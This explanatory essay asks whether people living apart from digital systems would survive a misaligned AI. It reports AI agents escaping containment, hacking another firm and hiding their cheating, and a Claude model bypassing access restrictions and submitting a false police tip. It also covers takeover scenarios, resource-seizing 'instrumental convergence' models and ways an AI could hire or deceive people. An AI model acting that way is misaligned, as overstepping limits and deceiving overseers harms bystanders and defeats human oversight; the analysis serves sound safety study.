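# Would people who live apart from digital systems be spared by a misaligned AI?

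## Misaligned AI, disconnection and shared resources

Most people encounter artificial intelligence (AI) through networked systems such as phones, bank accounts and power grids. Some people conclude that those who live without these systems would escape harm if AI began working against human interests. Others reply that a farmer with no telephone depends on the same sun and climate as everyone else. An AI that took land and energy for its own uses could ruin that farmer without ever interacting with them.

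The dispute involves four questions that people often treat as one: whether a misaligned AI could reach disconnected people, whether it would want the resources they live on, whether it would care enough about them to leave them those resources, and whether it would go looking for them. Answering one does not settle the others, since an AI might have no wish to find a remote village but still take the river the villagers drink from.

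### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

A misaligned AI pursues goals that differ from what its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users or society as a whole. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a real, small-scale case. During a safety exercise, over a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers for an assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their human supervisors had asked.

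A misaligned AI could pose a threat without being conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the opposite view a common misconception, because developers train AI systems towards complex strategic behaviour whether or not the systems strategise as people do. Saying that an AI "wants" electricity means only that it reliably picks actions that get it electricity.

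Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. A system that did the work of the best lawyers, generals, chemists and factory designers better than they could would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Some definitions are stricter or looser than this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported that US government documents will apply the phrase to AI in general. That usage would include a phone's autocorrect, so it is too broad to help answer who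 would survive a misaligned AI.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over human affairs without people's consent. For example, AI systems might run the armies, ports and power stations of every large country, stop obeying those countries' governments, and be impossible to switch off. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes cases where some group of humans still controls the AIs, or where the AIs gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deal. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a wider term, "loss of control scenario", for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A program that copied itself from server to server and resisted deletion would fit that description even if it had no power over human affairs.

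What happens to people after a takeover depends on the AIs' goals. An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. Suppose it dams a river to power its computers, and the reservoir drowns a village. If the next valley had been a slightly better site, it would have built the dam there instead. An AI with slight concern would give up only a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive, so it might choose the next valley even if that site were slightly worse.

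The electricity in this example is an instrumental goal, something wanted only because it helps to reach another goal, as most people want money for what it buys. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains the thesis of "instrumental convergence", that AIs are likely to adopt subgoals such as acquiring resources, preserving themselves and improving themselves, because these are useful for so many other goals. How much of a resource an AI would go on acquiring depends partly on whether its goal is bounded, meaning that a limited amount of resources is enough to meet it fully. Printing a million copies of a book is a bounded goal, unlike printing as many copies as possible. An AI with large enough ambitions might turn to industrial expansion, meaning fast growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers that build more of themselves.

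### What people can give up and what they cannot

A misaligned AI could affect people through the digital systems they use and through the shared resources they live on. A determined person can give up digital systems by closing their bank account and throwing away their phone, but everyone needs land, fresh water, sunlight, a stable climate and materials, whether or not they use technology.

Disconnected people are people who use few or no digital systems. They have little else in common, and four cases mark out the range.

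A city dweller who has stopped using digital systems still depends on other people's use of them. She has no smartphone or email address, but electric pumps bring her water, shops use software to order the bread she buys, and her hospital keeps its records on a server.

An off-grid household makes its own electricity and grows some of its food, but buys fuel and medicine. SurvivalBlog's *AI*, an essay on a website for people who prepare for disasters, tells readers that their stored food, fuel and solar panels will help them resist an AI takeover. However, stored food and fuel run out, and a household cannot make a replacement solar panel, so it stays independent only as long as its supplies and equipment last.

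A largely self-sufficient farming community raises its own food, saves its own seed and draws on its own wells. It trades a little, selling surplus grain or animals and buying salt, iron tools and perhaps vaccines. If that trade stopped, the harm would probably build up over years, as tools wore out and diseases returned, whereas a city resident who doesn't use digital systems would be in trouble within days.

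The United Nations defines uncontacted peoples as indigenous peoples, or parts of them, who have no regular contact with the majority population and tend to shun any contact with outsiders. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. The count comes from a campaigning organisation, and for some groups the only evidence is traces such as footprints, abandoned shelters and hunting trails. These peoples know that outsiders exist and choose to stay away from them. They get their food and shelter from their own forests, but most have metal tools, which they got by trading with other tribes, took from neighbouring communities, or found abandoned or washed up on shore.

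Statistics on internet use do not distinguish between these lives. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, publishes the standard estimate, which for 2026 is that 2 billion people are offline and 6.3 billion, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet (ITU, 2026). Many of those 2 billion live within reach of modern industry. Some 18 per cent of urban residents are offline, compared with 37 per cent of rural ones. In low-income countries, 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone but only 32 per cent of the population uses the internet, so many phone owners there are offline. Worldwide, 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G signal. Roughly 250 million do not, so at least seven in eight of the people offline live in areas with coverage.

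Being offline is weak evidence that someone could manage without the wired economy. An offline family may still buy rice from a trader who orders by phone, and cook it on gas that came through a computerised port. Far fewer people are self-sufficient than are offline. Survival International estimates that the largest uncontacted people, the Mashco Piro of Peru, number about 750. Even if all 196 uncontacted groups were that large, they would total about 150,000 people, or fewer than one in ten thousand of those whom ITU counts as offline. Many more people must live in farming communities that could survive without trade, but the ITU figures don't separate them from other offline people.

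### Four routes of harm

An AI could harm people through the digital systems they use. It could deceive them with a forged voice, blackmail them with their own messages or empty their accounts. Such harms would mostly affect users, but a pensioner who has never used a computer still has a pension record in a database, which an AI could alter.

Harm can also come through broken infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report* describes critical infrastructure as organisations, facilities or systems of major importance to the functioning of society, in sectors such as food, energy and transport. When these fail, people who had no part in the failure are affected too. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research project that collects experts' expectations about technology, cites a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, when driverless taxis were not prepared and traffic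 came to a standstill. A driver who had never ordered a driverless taxi could be stuck in the same traffic. No AI caused that outage, but an AI that cut the power on purpose would affect bystanders in the same way.

A third possibility is that an AI deliberately tries to kill or subdue people. Redwood Research distinguishes two motives for mass killing. It might help AIs seize or keep power, or it might satisfy a preference about humans that the AIs acquired in training. Such an attack could reach people who own no digital devices, for example through an engineered disease that they catch from a neighbour.

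The last route is harm as a side effect of resource use, as with the dam and the village. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, describes how, at the largest scale, an AI might capture the sun's energy, cover the Earth's surface with data centres, power plants and factories, or scorch it with their waste heat. This could kill people who neither used the AI nor were targeted by it.

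Human industry already harms disconnected people in this way. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, about 500 Hongana Manyawa live without outside contact in a forest that companies are digging up for nickel. Survival International, a campaigning organisation, says the companies have known about these people for at least a dozen years. It also judges that resource extraction and exploitation threaten 96 per cent of all uncontacted groups, with logging the most widespread danger. Unlike a superintelligence after a takeover, mining companies answer to courts and customers, and one major partner has pulled out of the Halmahera project. The example shows that people can lose their land to an industry they have never dealt with, but it doesn't show how an AI would behave, which depends on its goals.

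### The disconnection view and the resource view

The disconnection view holds that living apart from digital systems would largely protect people from a misaligned AI. On this view, such an AI would do its damage through networks and the infrastructure that relies on them, so people who need neither would mostly avoid it.

According to the resource view, an AI that took or spoiled shared resources would harm even disconnected people it had never dealt with and had no interest in harming, because everyone depends on land, water, sunlight and a stable climate.

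SurvivalBlog's *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI* puts the disconnection view in practical terms. It imagines an escaped AI spreading across the world's servers and taking control of surveillance, media, banks and governments. In this scenario, the worst place to be is an internet-wired apartment in a big city, and the best is an off-grid farm or ranch with gravity-fed spring water. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* takes the resource view. It accepts that an AI might not go out of its way to target remote populations, but argues that they would still have to live with the side effects of whatever it did next. The two texts largely cover different periods. SurvivalBlog describes the struggle for control, which it imagines lasting about twelve days, though it allows for anything from minutes to years. AISafety.info mostly discusses the time after an AI has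 won.

### What it would mean to be spared

"Spared" can mean at least three things. It can mean that people are unharmed, so the AI's actions cause them no death, injury or serious loss. It can mean that they survive, even if harmed, in any condition from comfortable to wretched. Or it can mean that they are free to go on living as before, which requires keeping the land, water and independence their way of life needs.

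People could survive a misaligned AI and still lose their way of life. Redwood Research points out that an AI with an extremely small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. A farming community there would survive without its farms. A village might instead lose a tenth of its people to an epidemic and then return to its fields, badly harmed but free to live as it had before.

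The history of the Juma, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, shows the difference between staying alive and continuing to live on one's own land, though no AI was involved. Massacre and disease had reduced them to six people by 1998, when the government's Indigenous affairs agency moved them more than 500 kilometres from their territory. They survived the move but did not live on their own land again for some fifteen years. Mandeí Juma, one of the six, told Survival International that being taken from the land killed her aunt.

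Disconnected people may make the difference between the death of most humans and extinction, the death of every human. Definitions of extinction vary, however. Redwood Research counts an extinction only if a takeover causes it within 300 years, and it counts people as dead if an AI has copied their brains into a computer against their wishes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise discussed in the AISafety.info article, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The uncontacted Mashco Piro and Hongana Manyawa together number about 1,250. If only they survived, undisturbed in their forests, the outcome would count as human extinction under the tournament's definition, even though both peoples had been spared.

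## The argument that disconnected people would be spared

The disconnection view says that disconnected people would go on living much as they do now while a misaligned AI took over everything else. To reach that conclusion, someone has to accept four premises:

1. The AI acts only through digital systems. It can send messages, move money and operate equipment attached to a network, but it has no physical forces of its own.
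2. Disconnected people do not depend on anything the AI would disrupt.
3. The AI has no use for what they live on, such as their land and water.
4. The AI has no reason to seek them out.

The argument needs all four premises, because if any one is false, the AI could harm a remote village even if the other three are true. If premise 1 is false and the AI runs a laboratory, it could release an engineered disease against an enemy army, and a soldier on leave could carry the disease home to a village the AI had never considered. If premise 2 is false because the village's wells have electric pumps, the village could lose its water when the AI shuts down the grid to put pressure on a distant government. If premise 3 is false, the AI might want the village's river to cool its computers, and it could take the river without any machines of its own by ordering a dam from a construction firm and paying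 by bank transfer. If premise 4 is false, perhaps because the villagers are sheltering people who sabotaged a data centre, the AI could offer a reward to anyone who burns the village down.

Present-day evidence can test whether AI systems act only through networks and whether disconnected people depend on what those networks run. Whether an AI would want people's land, or want them dead, depends on its goals, which later sections discuss.

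### Who makes the argument

James Rawles, the founder of SurvivalBlog, bases his advice to move to an off-grid farm on a day-by-day scenario in which an AI escapes. By day seven the AI controls surveillance and the media, is looting banks, and has bribed, threatened or blackmailed political and business leaders. On day nine it attacks the infrastructure of countries that refuse its demands. On day ten it ruins the lives of people who call for resistance, and on day twelve it declares world peace and launches a global digital currency.

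Rawles's AI seizes only what helps it control people, and never takes farmland, opens a mine or builds a power station. Such an AI needs living subjects and would have little hold over a family that barters for what it cannot grow, so the advice makes sense for this scenario. The same advice could be bad if the AI had a different goal. Rawles tells readers to move to thinly populated farming regions far from large cities, but an AI that wanted to build solar farms might choose those same regions because they have plenty of open land and few buildings to clear. The advice therefore depends on an unstated assumption about what the AI wants.

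In a later essay on SurvivalBlog, Rawles estimates a better than even chance of human extinction or near-extinction if an AI turns against humanity. The advice could therefore help a family only in a milder outcome, or by helping them be among the few survivors of a near-extinction. He says a well-stocked household can "fly under the radar", but he also encourages readers to supply people who are fighting the AI. That would give an AI trying to crush the resistance a reason to look for those readers. Rawles already expects to be a target because he has criticised AI in public. On this account, an AI would have a reason to seek out even disconnected people if they criticised it or helped its opponents.

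A different defence draws on evolutionary biology and game theory and concerns humanity as a whole. It holds that even a powerful misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because groups with conflicting aims seldom fight until one destroys the other. Some groups cooperate. For example, gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam close to their young, which would be easy prey, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most ignore each other, as people and plankton usually do.

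Defenders of this argument say that greater capability alone is no reason to expect more destruction, because it makes both destructive and harmless options easier. A new technology might let people kill whole swarms of jellyfish, but it might also give them better ways to stay clear of jellyfish, and they would use whichever was easier. In the same way, an AI that needed electricity might seize the power grid, or it might find it easier to invent a better source of energy and leave people theirs.

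Defenders of the argument stress that fighting is a bad option largely because the weaker side hits back. But this matters less as the gap in ability grows, and a village could do almost no damage to a superintelligence. By leaving the village alone, the AI would still give up whatever the site was worth to it. Defenders also concede that indifference can kill, since people have wiped out rainforest species that they had nothing against.

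Even if the argument succeeds, it does not clearly show that disconnected people would be safer than others. If cooperation keeps people alive, the safest are those with something to offer an AI, and a chip engineer has more to offer than a hunter in the Amazon. Remote people would have an advantage only if survival depended on the AI not noticing them.

### Reach through machines and people

Premise 1 is true in the sense that an AI is a program running on computers, so whatever it does begins as a signal in a digital system. But that signal might move a machine or reach a person who follows instructions in a message, and either could affect a farmer with no telephone.

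*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, compares the world's driverless cars, drones and household robots to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be an AI. It focuses mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. If many robots shared a security flaw, an attacker might need only one hack or software update to command them all. The paper mostly considers attacks by hostile states, organised groups and criminals, but it also includes a misaligned AGI as a possible attacker.

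Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks in the area, while other vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be at direct risk from blast, fire or chemicals, whether or not they own a robot or even a phone.

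The port attack is an imagined worst case, and Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. A hijacked fleet of today's robots would also endanger cities long before it endangered a mountain village. Few of the machines in the paper have much use in farming country. Crop-spraying drones are one exception, but they soon have to land and recharge. An AI that built its own machines could send them further, but it would need some reason to do so.

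People can already go almost anywhere, and AI systems have begun to hire them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do physical tasks. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements on the site, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver more beer when supplies ran low.

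The scale of this trade is easy to overstate. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups, but describes the work as small and sometimes strange, such as checking that a shop's address exists. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Most of the agents work for a company or a developer, so a human is usually paying.

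AI agents have also hired people for steadier jobs. Fortune (2026) describes businesses that the company Andon Labs runs through teams of AI agents. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without human help. Another agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. An AI acting against its developers would have no such company behind it, but it could pretend to have one. Someone interviewed by phone and paid by bank transfer may have no easy way to check.

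None of these agents was trying to hurt anyone, but they show that an AI with no body can pay people to do physical work, and a hired person can reach a farm that has no internet connection. Deceiving people would also work. On SurvivalBlog, Rawles predicts that an AI will escape from a computer with no outside connection by bribing or tricking one of its developers into plugging in a cable. An AI could bribe or trick a disconnected household's neighbours in the same way.

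An AI can also affect people by sending false information to institutions that have power over them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what its AI model Claude did on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-fetching tool.

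Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police. The department learned of it only when Anthropic contacted it on 7 October.

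The tip is weak evidence that an AI would act out of malice, but better evidence that it could reach people who live offline. Claude was carrying out an exercise, and Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. The company attributes most of them to "persistence", a habit of working around a restriction when a task cannot go ahead as given. But a tip submitted through a police form could bring officers to someone's home. Rawles's scenario includes "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to a person's home, and this works even if the person has no computer. The Philadelphia tip failed at the first check, but a more capable AI that meant to deceive would presumably write a more convincing one.

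An AI that acts only through digital systems can still affect things offline, as an agent does when it has beer delivered. Someone might defend premise 1 by making it stricter, so that the AI's effects also stay inside digital systems. The premises about goals would then be unnecessary, because the AI could not take a river whatever its goals were. But the looser premise is closer to the truth, at least for today's systems. Under that premise, people are protected only to the extent that they live far from networked machines and from anyone who would take an AI's money or believe its messages.

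### Who lost out in a real blackout

An AI could also harm disconnected people without coming near them, by cutting off something they need. Electricity is the clearest example. At 12.33 pm on 28 April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost power. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025), Spain lost generation equal to 60 per cent of its demand at that moment within five seconds. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, which summarises the European grid operators' report, puts the number of people affected at about 60 million. Neither an AI nor a hacker seems to have been responsible. The Spanish minister Sara Aagesen, quoted by DW, blamed a voltage surge that set off a chain reaction and said there was no sign of a cyberattack.

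The failure spread quickly to things that have little to do with the internet. Trains stopped in tunnels, petrol pumps failed and hospitals switched to generators (The Olive Press, 2026). In *Blackout in Spain*, Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues describe a severe impact on emergency medical services during the outage, which lasted more than ten hours. A person who had never sent an email could have been on one of those trains or waiting for an ambulance.

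Within a week of the blackout, Spain's public polling institute, CIS, asked people how it had affected them. *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025) reports that 52.4 per cent said a lot or quite a bit, and 46.2 per cent said little or not at all. When asked what they had missed most, 62.1 per cent named electricity at home, for purposes such as cooking or keeping food and medicine cold, 55.5 per cent named phones, and only 26.3 per cent named the internet. Giving up the internet would therefore have spared people one of the smaller losses, but someone without a computer who cooked with electricity or kept insulin in a fridge would still have been affected by the loss of power.

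The outage also killed people, though estimates of how many vary. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* mentions eight reported deaths. Spain's mortality monitoring system estimated 147 more deaths than expected over three days, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no increase. The rise was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, at about 94 deaths. The monitoring cannot show what each person died of. Older people are more likely to live without the internet, so many of those at greatest risk may have been disconnected in that sense.

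The blackout did not reach the Canary Islands, the Balearic Islands, Ceuta or Melilla, so CIS left their residents out of the survey. People there use phones and bank cards as mainlanders do, but they kept their power while a mainland pensioner with no phone lost it. The difference was where their electricity came from, not whether they used digital systems.

Old-fashioned equipment helped on the mainland. Card payments failed but cash still worked, and 49.6 per cent of people in the survey already had a battery-powered radio. Most listeners rated its information highly. Of all respondents, 41.6 per cent said they had lacked something at home, and about a third of those wanted a way to cook without electricity. An off-grid household would normally have cash, a battery-powered radio and a way to cook without electricity, and might not have noticed the blackout until someone drove out to buy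 petrol.

The blackout lasted only about ten hours, however, and a deliberate attack could cause a much longer one. Most people can live for a day on the food they have at home. But large power transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to make, so an attack that destroyed many of them could leave a region without electricity for years, and the main problem would then be growing enough food.

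### Farming after industry stops

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled what would happen to harvests if electrical grids failed worldwide and most industry stopped. They list coordinated cyberattacks as one possible cause, alongside solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and an extreme pandemic. They studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

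The researchers divided the world's cropland into a fine grid and matched each cell's yield to its use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, and to its climate and soil. The model has the form

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where each x is one of those factors and each β measures how strongly yield varies with it. Because the model works with the logarithm of yield, each factor multiplies the harvest instead of adding a fixed number of tonnes. If two fields use the same amount of fertiliser, losing it costs both the same percentage of their crop. A field that never had any fertiliser loses nothing.

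They then changed the inputs to match a world without industry. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop, farmers have roughly a tenth of their usual fertiliser, and stored diesel keeps tractors running. By the second year, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides have run out. Cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure is the only source of added nitrogen.

Wheat yields fall by 37 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent after that, and corn yields by 30 and then 48 per cent. Rice changes less between the two periods, from a loss of 32 per cent to one of 35. Soybeans lose only 15 per cent at first, but 42 per cent once the stocks have gone. The losses also differ by region:

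| Region | Average yield loss in the first year | Average yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | about 26% | about 26% |
| Asia | about 32% | about 32% |
| Europe and South America | about 25% | about 44% |
| North America and Oceania | about 30% | about 48% |

For Africa and Asia the table gives the average over both periods, which differed little. Some heavily industrialised areas, such as parts of Central Europe, could lose up to 75 per cent. The pattern supports premise 2 for farmers who already work by hand, rely on rain and spread manure. They have few industrial inputs to lose, and the model suggests that the lowest-yielding areas would lose little or nothing.

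There are reasons to be cautious about those farmers' prospects. The data on machinery and pesticides are thinnest in Africa, where the researchers had to discard many cells, and the model is least accurate where yields are very low. A smaller percentage loss can also hurt more, because a family that only just feeds itself goes hungry if it loses a quarter of its crop, while a farm with a large surplus can lose half and still feed its owners.

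Moersdorf and colleagues believe that real losses would probably be larger than they estimate, because they had no suitable data on seeds, tools or farmers' knowledge of older methods. Most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy again each year, and there might not be enough traditional seed to replace it. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a 60 per cent loss. The model also leaves out migration. The world's food reserves typically last four to seven months, and when they ran out, many city residents would probably head for places that still had food.

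An AI would also have reason to avoid causing a worldwide grid failure. It runs on electricity, so the failure would shut it down too unless it already had its own power stations and people or robots to maintain them. In Rawles's scenario, the AI attacks only the infrastructure of countries that defy it. The modelling is therefore closer to a worst case for harm through broken infrastructure than to a prediction of what a misaligned AI would do.

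### How well each group is protected

Being disconnected helps against harms that travel by network. Much of what Rawles describes, from deepfakes to looted banks, would not reach people with no phone or bank account. A campaign of persuasion that turned half a country against its government might not reach them either, except through their neighbours. The four kinds of disconnected people in the previous section have this protection to different degrees, and they differ much more in how they would cope with broken infrastructure.

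Among disconnected people, a city dweller with no smartphone or email address has the least protection. She is hard to deceive online, and with some cash and a battery radio she would cope better than many of her neighbours in a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Her fridge would still stop working, though, and she might not be able to get an ambulance. If the failure lasted for months, she would need food from outside the city like everyone else there. She also lives among delivery vehicles, drones and household robots that an AI might hijack, and a false report could bring the police to her home.

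An off-grid household could get through a ten-hour blackout with little trouble, and a well-stocked one might manage for a year. After that, it would depend on things it has to buy. In the model, tractors run on stored diesel for the first year only because farming gets priority over other uses, and a private household could not count on a share. If the household grows vegetables from hybrid seed, later harvests might be poor. It is also easier to find than its owners may hope, because buying the land, the solar panels and probably a vehicle left records. An AI looking for the household could use those records to locate it and pay someone to drive there.

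A largely self-sufficient farming community comes closest to meeting premise 2 while still living among other people. It saves its own seed, so it avoids one of the main dangers that the crop model leaves out, and losing trade would hurt it only slowly. Its greatest difficulty after a collapse might be hungry strangers, many more of whom would reach a village an hour's walk from a city than one on a remote plateau. An AI could reach the community through traders, officials or other visitors, though it would need a reason to make the effort.

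Uncontacted peoples are the best protected against broken infrastructure and deception. All of Rawles's twelve-day scenario could happen without the Mashco Piro noticing. They have no bank or power supply to lose, no police station nearby to receive a false report, and little need for outside trade. But an AI with money could hire the loggers and miners who already threaten them. These peoples cannot easily move elsewhere or buy food if they lose the forest, so their safety depends almost entirely on whether the AI, or anyone working for it, wants their land.

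## The argument that an indifferent AI would take what everyone lives on

The resource view's claim that an AI could ruin people it had no wish to harm rests on four premises:

1. The AI could achieve its goal better with more resources.
2. The AI is indifferent to what happens to people.
3. The AI is able to take the resources people live on, even if they resist.
4. Taking those resources would bring the AI more than it cost.

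Suppose people farm a sunny valley, and an AI that needs electricity could cover the valley with solar panels. Nobody can stop the AI, it gives no weight to the farmers' lives, and the panels would produce far more energy than it would use to clear the land and build them. The AI would build the panels whether or not the farmers used digital systems.

### How the argument developed

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version of this argument in 2008. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), which announced that work on his website, lists "drives" that almost all goal-seeking systems would share, including drives to improve themselves, to protect their goals from modification, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

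Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could no longer win games. The robot could get useful things from people by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Nothing in its goal favours trade over murder, so it would use whichever method worked best.

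Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly counteracts it. A robot whose goal also penalised theft would have a reason not to rob banks. Omohundro therefore recommends giving such systems cooperative goals and backing these up with laws and enforcement like those that restrain people.

According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea in 2012 into instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would still tend to gather resources. Some critics object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that a weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move but can predict that the program will win. Similarly, people might be unable to guess an AI's plans but still expect them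 to involve gathering resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares (2023) quotes this line in *But why would the AI kill us?* and adds that living things store energy an AI could burn to speed up whatever it was doing. An AI that captured all of the sun's output would also leave the Earth to freeze, killing people even if it had no use for their bodies.

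Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and that the plants and other living matter on it hold about 100 million joules. Burning all of that matter would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Over a year, the sunlight provides more than thirty times the energy in the living matter, so an AI that planned to stay would gain much more from occupying a forest's land than from burning the forest. People living in that forest would be at risk mainly because they occupied useful land.

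### A model of an agent and its resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They built a mathematical model to state exactly when an agent would take resources from a place it did not care about.

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which has a state. A valley, for example, might be farmed, forested or covered in solar panels. At each time step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the region's next state depends on that action and its current state.

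The agent also has a pool of resources that it can divide among the regions. Its possible actions in a region depend on the resources it allocates there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. Technology also counts as a resource, since a method for making steel lets the agent turn ore into something more useful. The agent cannot affect a distant region of space until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to travel there.

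The agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. It scores every region separately and adds up the results:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value the agent places on it. The agent picks a plan with the highest total value among those its resources allow. Regions affect one another only through the pool, which lets the agent use in one region what it gained in another.

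The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same in every state, so a ruined valley counts the same as a thriving one. An action is null if it produces no new resources. Leaving the valley alone is null, but so is bombing it for no gain, so a null action can still be harmful. Mining the valley at a profit is non-null.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every step returns at least the resources it used and at least one step yields something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return that energy. This example is a little looser than their definition, which does not allow a loss at any step. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources at the start. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves spare.

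### What the three theorems prove

Theorem 1 concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent, such as the farmers' valley. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan takes new resources from the valley. If the compatible plan takes nothing from the valley, the agent can add the cheap lunch and still carry out the rest of the plan, because the lunch uses only spare resources and returns them. The other regions end up exactly as before, and the valley's state does not affect the score, so the new plan is as good as the old one.

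This result is weak because the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to prefer leaving the valley alone. The agent could still leave it alone without losing anything. For a free lunch, however, the conclusion holds whatever the agent wants in other regions, because a free lunch is compatible with any plan.

Theorem 2 adds a reason for the agent to take resources from the valley. Let u be the highest score the agent could reach in the other regions without anything from the valley. If a cheap lunch in the valley would make possible a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, then every best plan takes something from the valley. A plan that took nothing could score at most u elsewhere, and the valley would add the same amount to the total either way, so that plan could not be the best.

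The theorem proves only that the agent takes something. That could be as little as a spot for one solar panel on a rocky hillside, which the farmers might never notice. To conclude that the agent takes the whole valley, one must also assume that each further piece would be worth having.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the valley to a limited extent. Let Δu be the difference, on the agent's own scoring, between the best and worst states the valley could be in. If the valley's resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere by more than Δu, every best plan takes something from the valley. For example, suppose an agent can score 10 in the other regions without the valley's resources and 13 with them. If Δu is 2, the gain of 3 outweighs even the worst damage to the valley. If Δu is 4, the theorem does not apply, and the agent's choice depends on how much damage taking the resources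 would do.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s, which stand for ordered matter, and Xs, which stand for matter the agent has used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the symbol into an X. It can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. At the end, it counts the 1s in each region, multiplies each count by the weight it gives that region, and adds up the results.

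In this example, people live in region h, which starts as 1111, and another region, a, starts as 0000. The agent assigns a weight of 0 to h and 1 to a, and it starts with no energy.

If the agent spares h, it has to get its energy from a. It burns two of the 0s there and uses the energy to turn the other two into 1s, so a ends as XX11 and the agent scores 2. It cannot do better, because burning only one 0 gives it enough energy for only one change, and burning three leaves only one symbol to change. If the agent burns all of h instead, it gets four units of energy and turns every 0 in a into a 1, so a ends as 1111, h ends as XXXX, and the agent scores 4.

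It could also burn only part of h:

| Symbols burned in h | Most 1s the agent can have in a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

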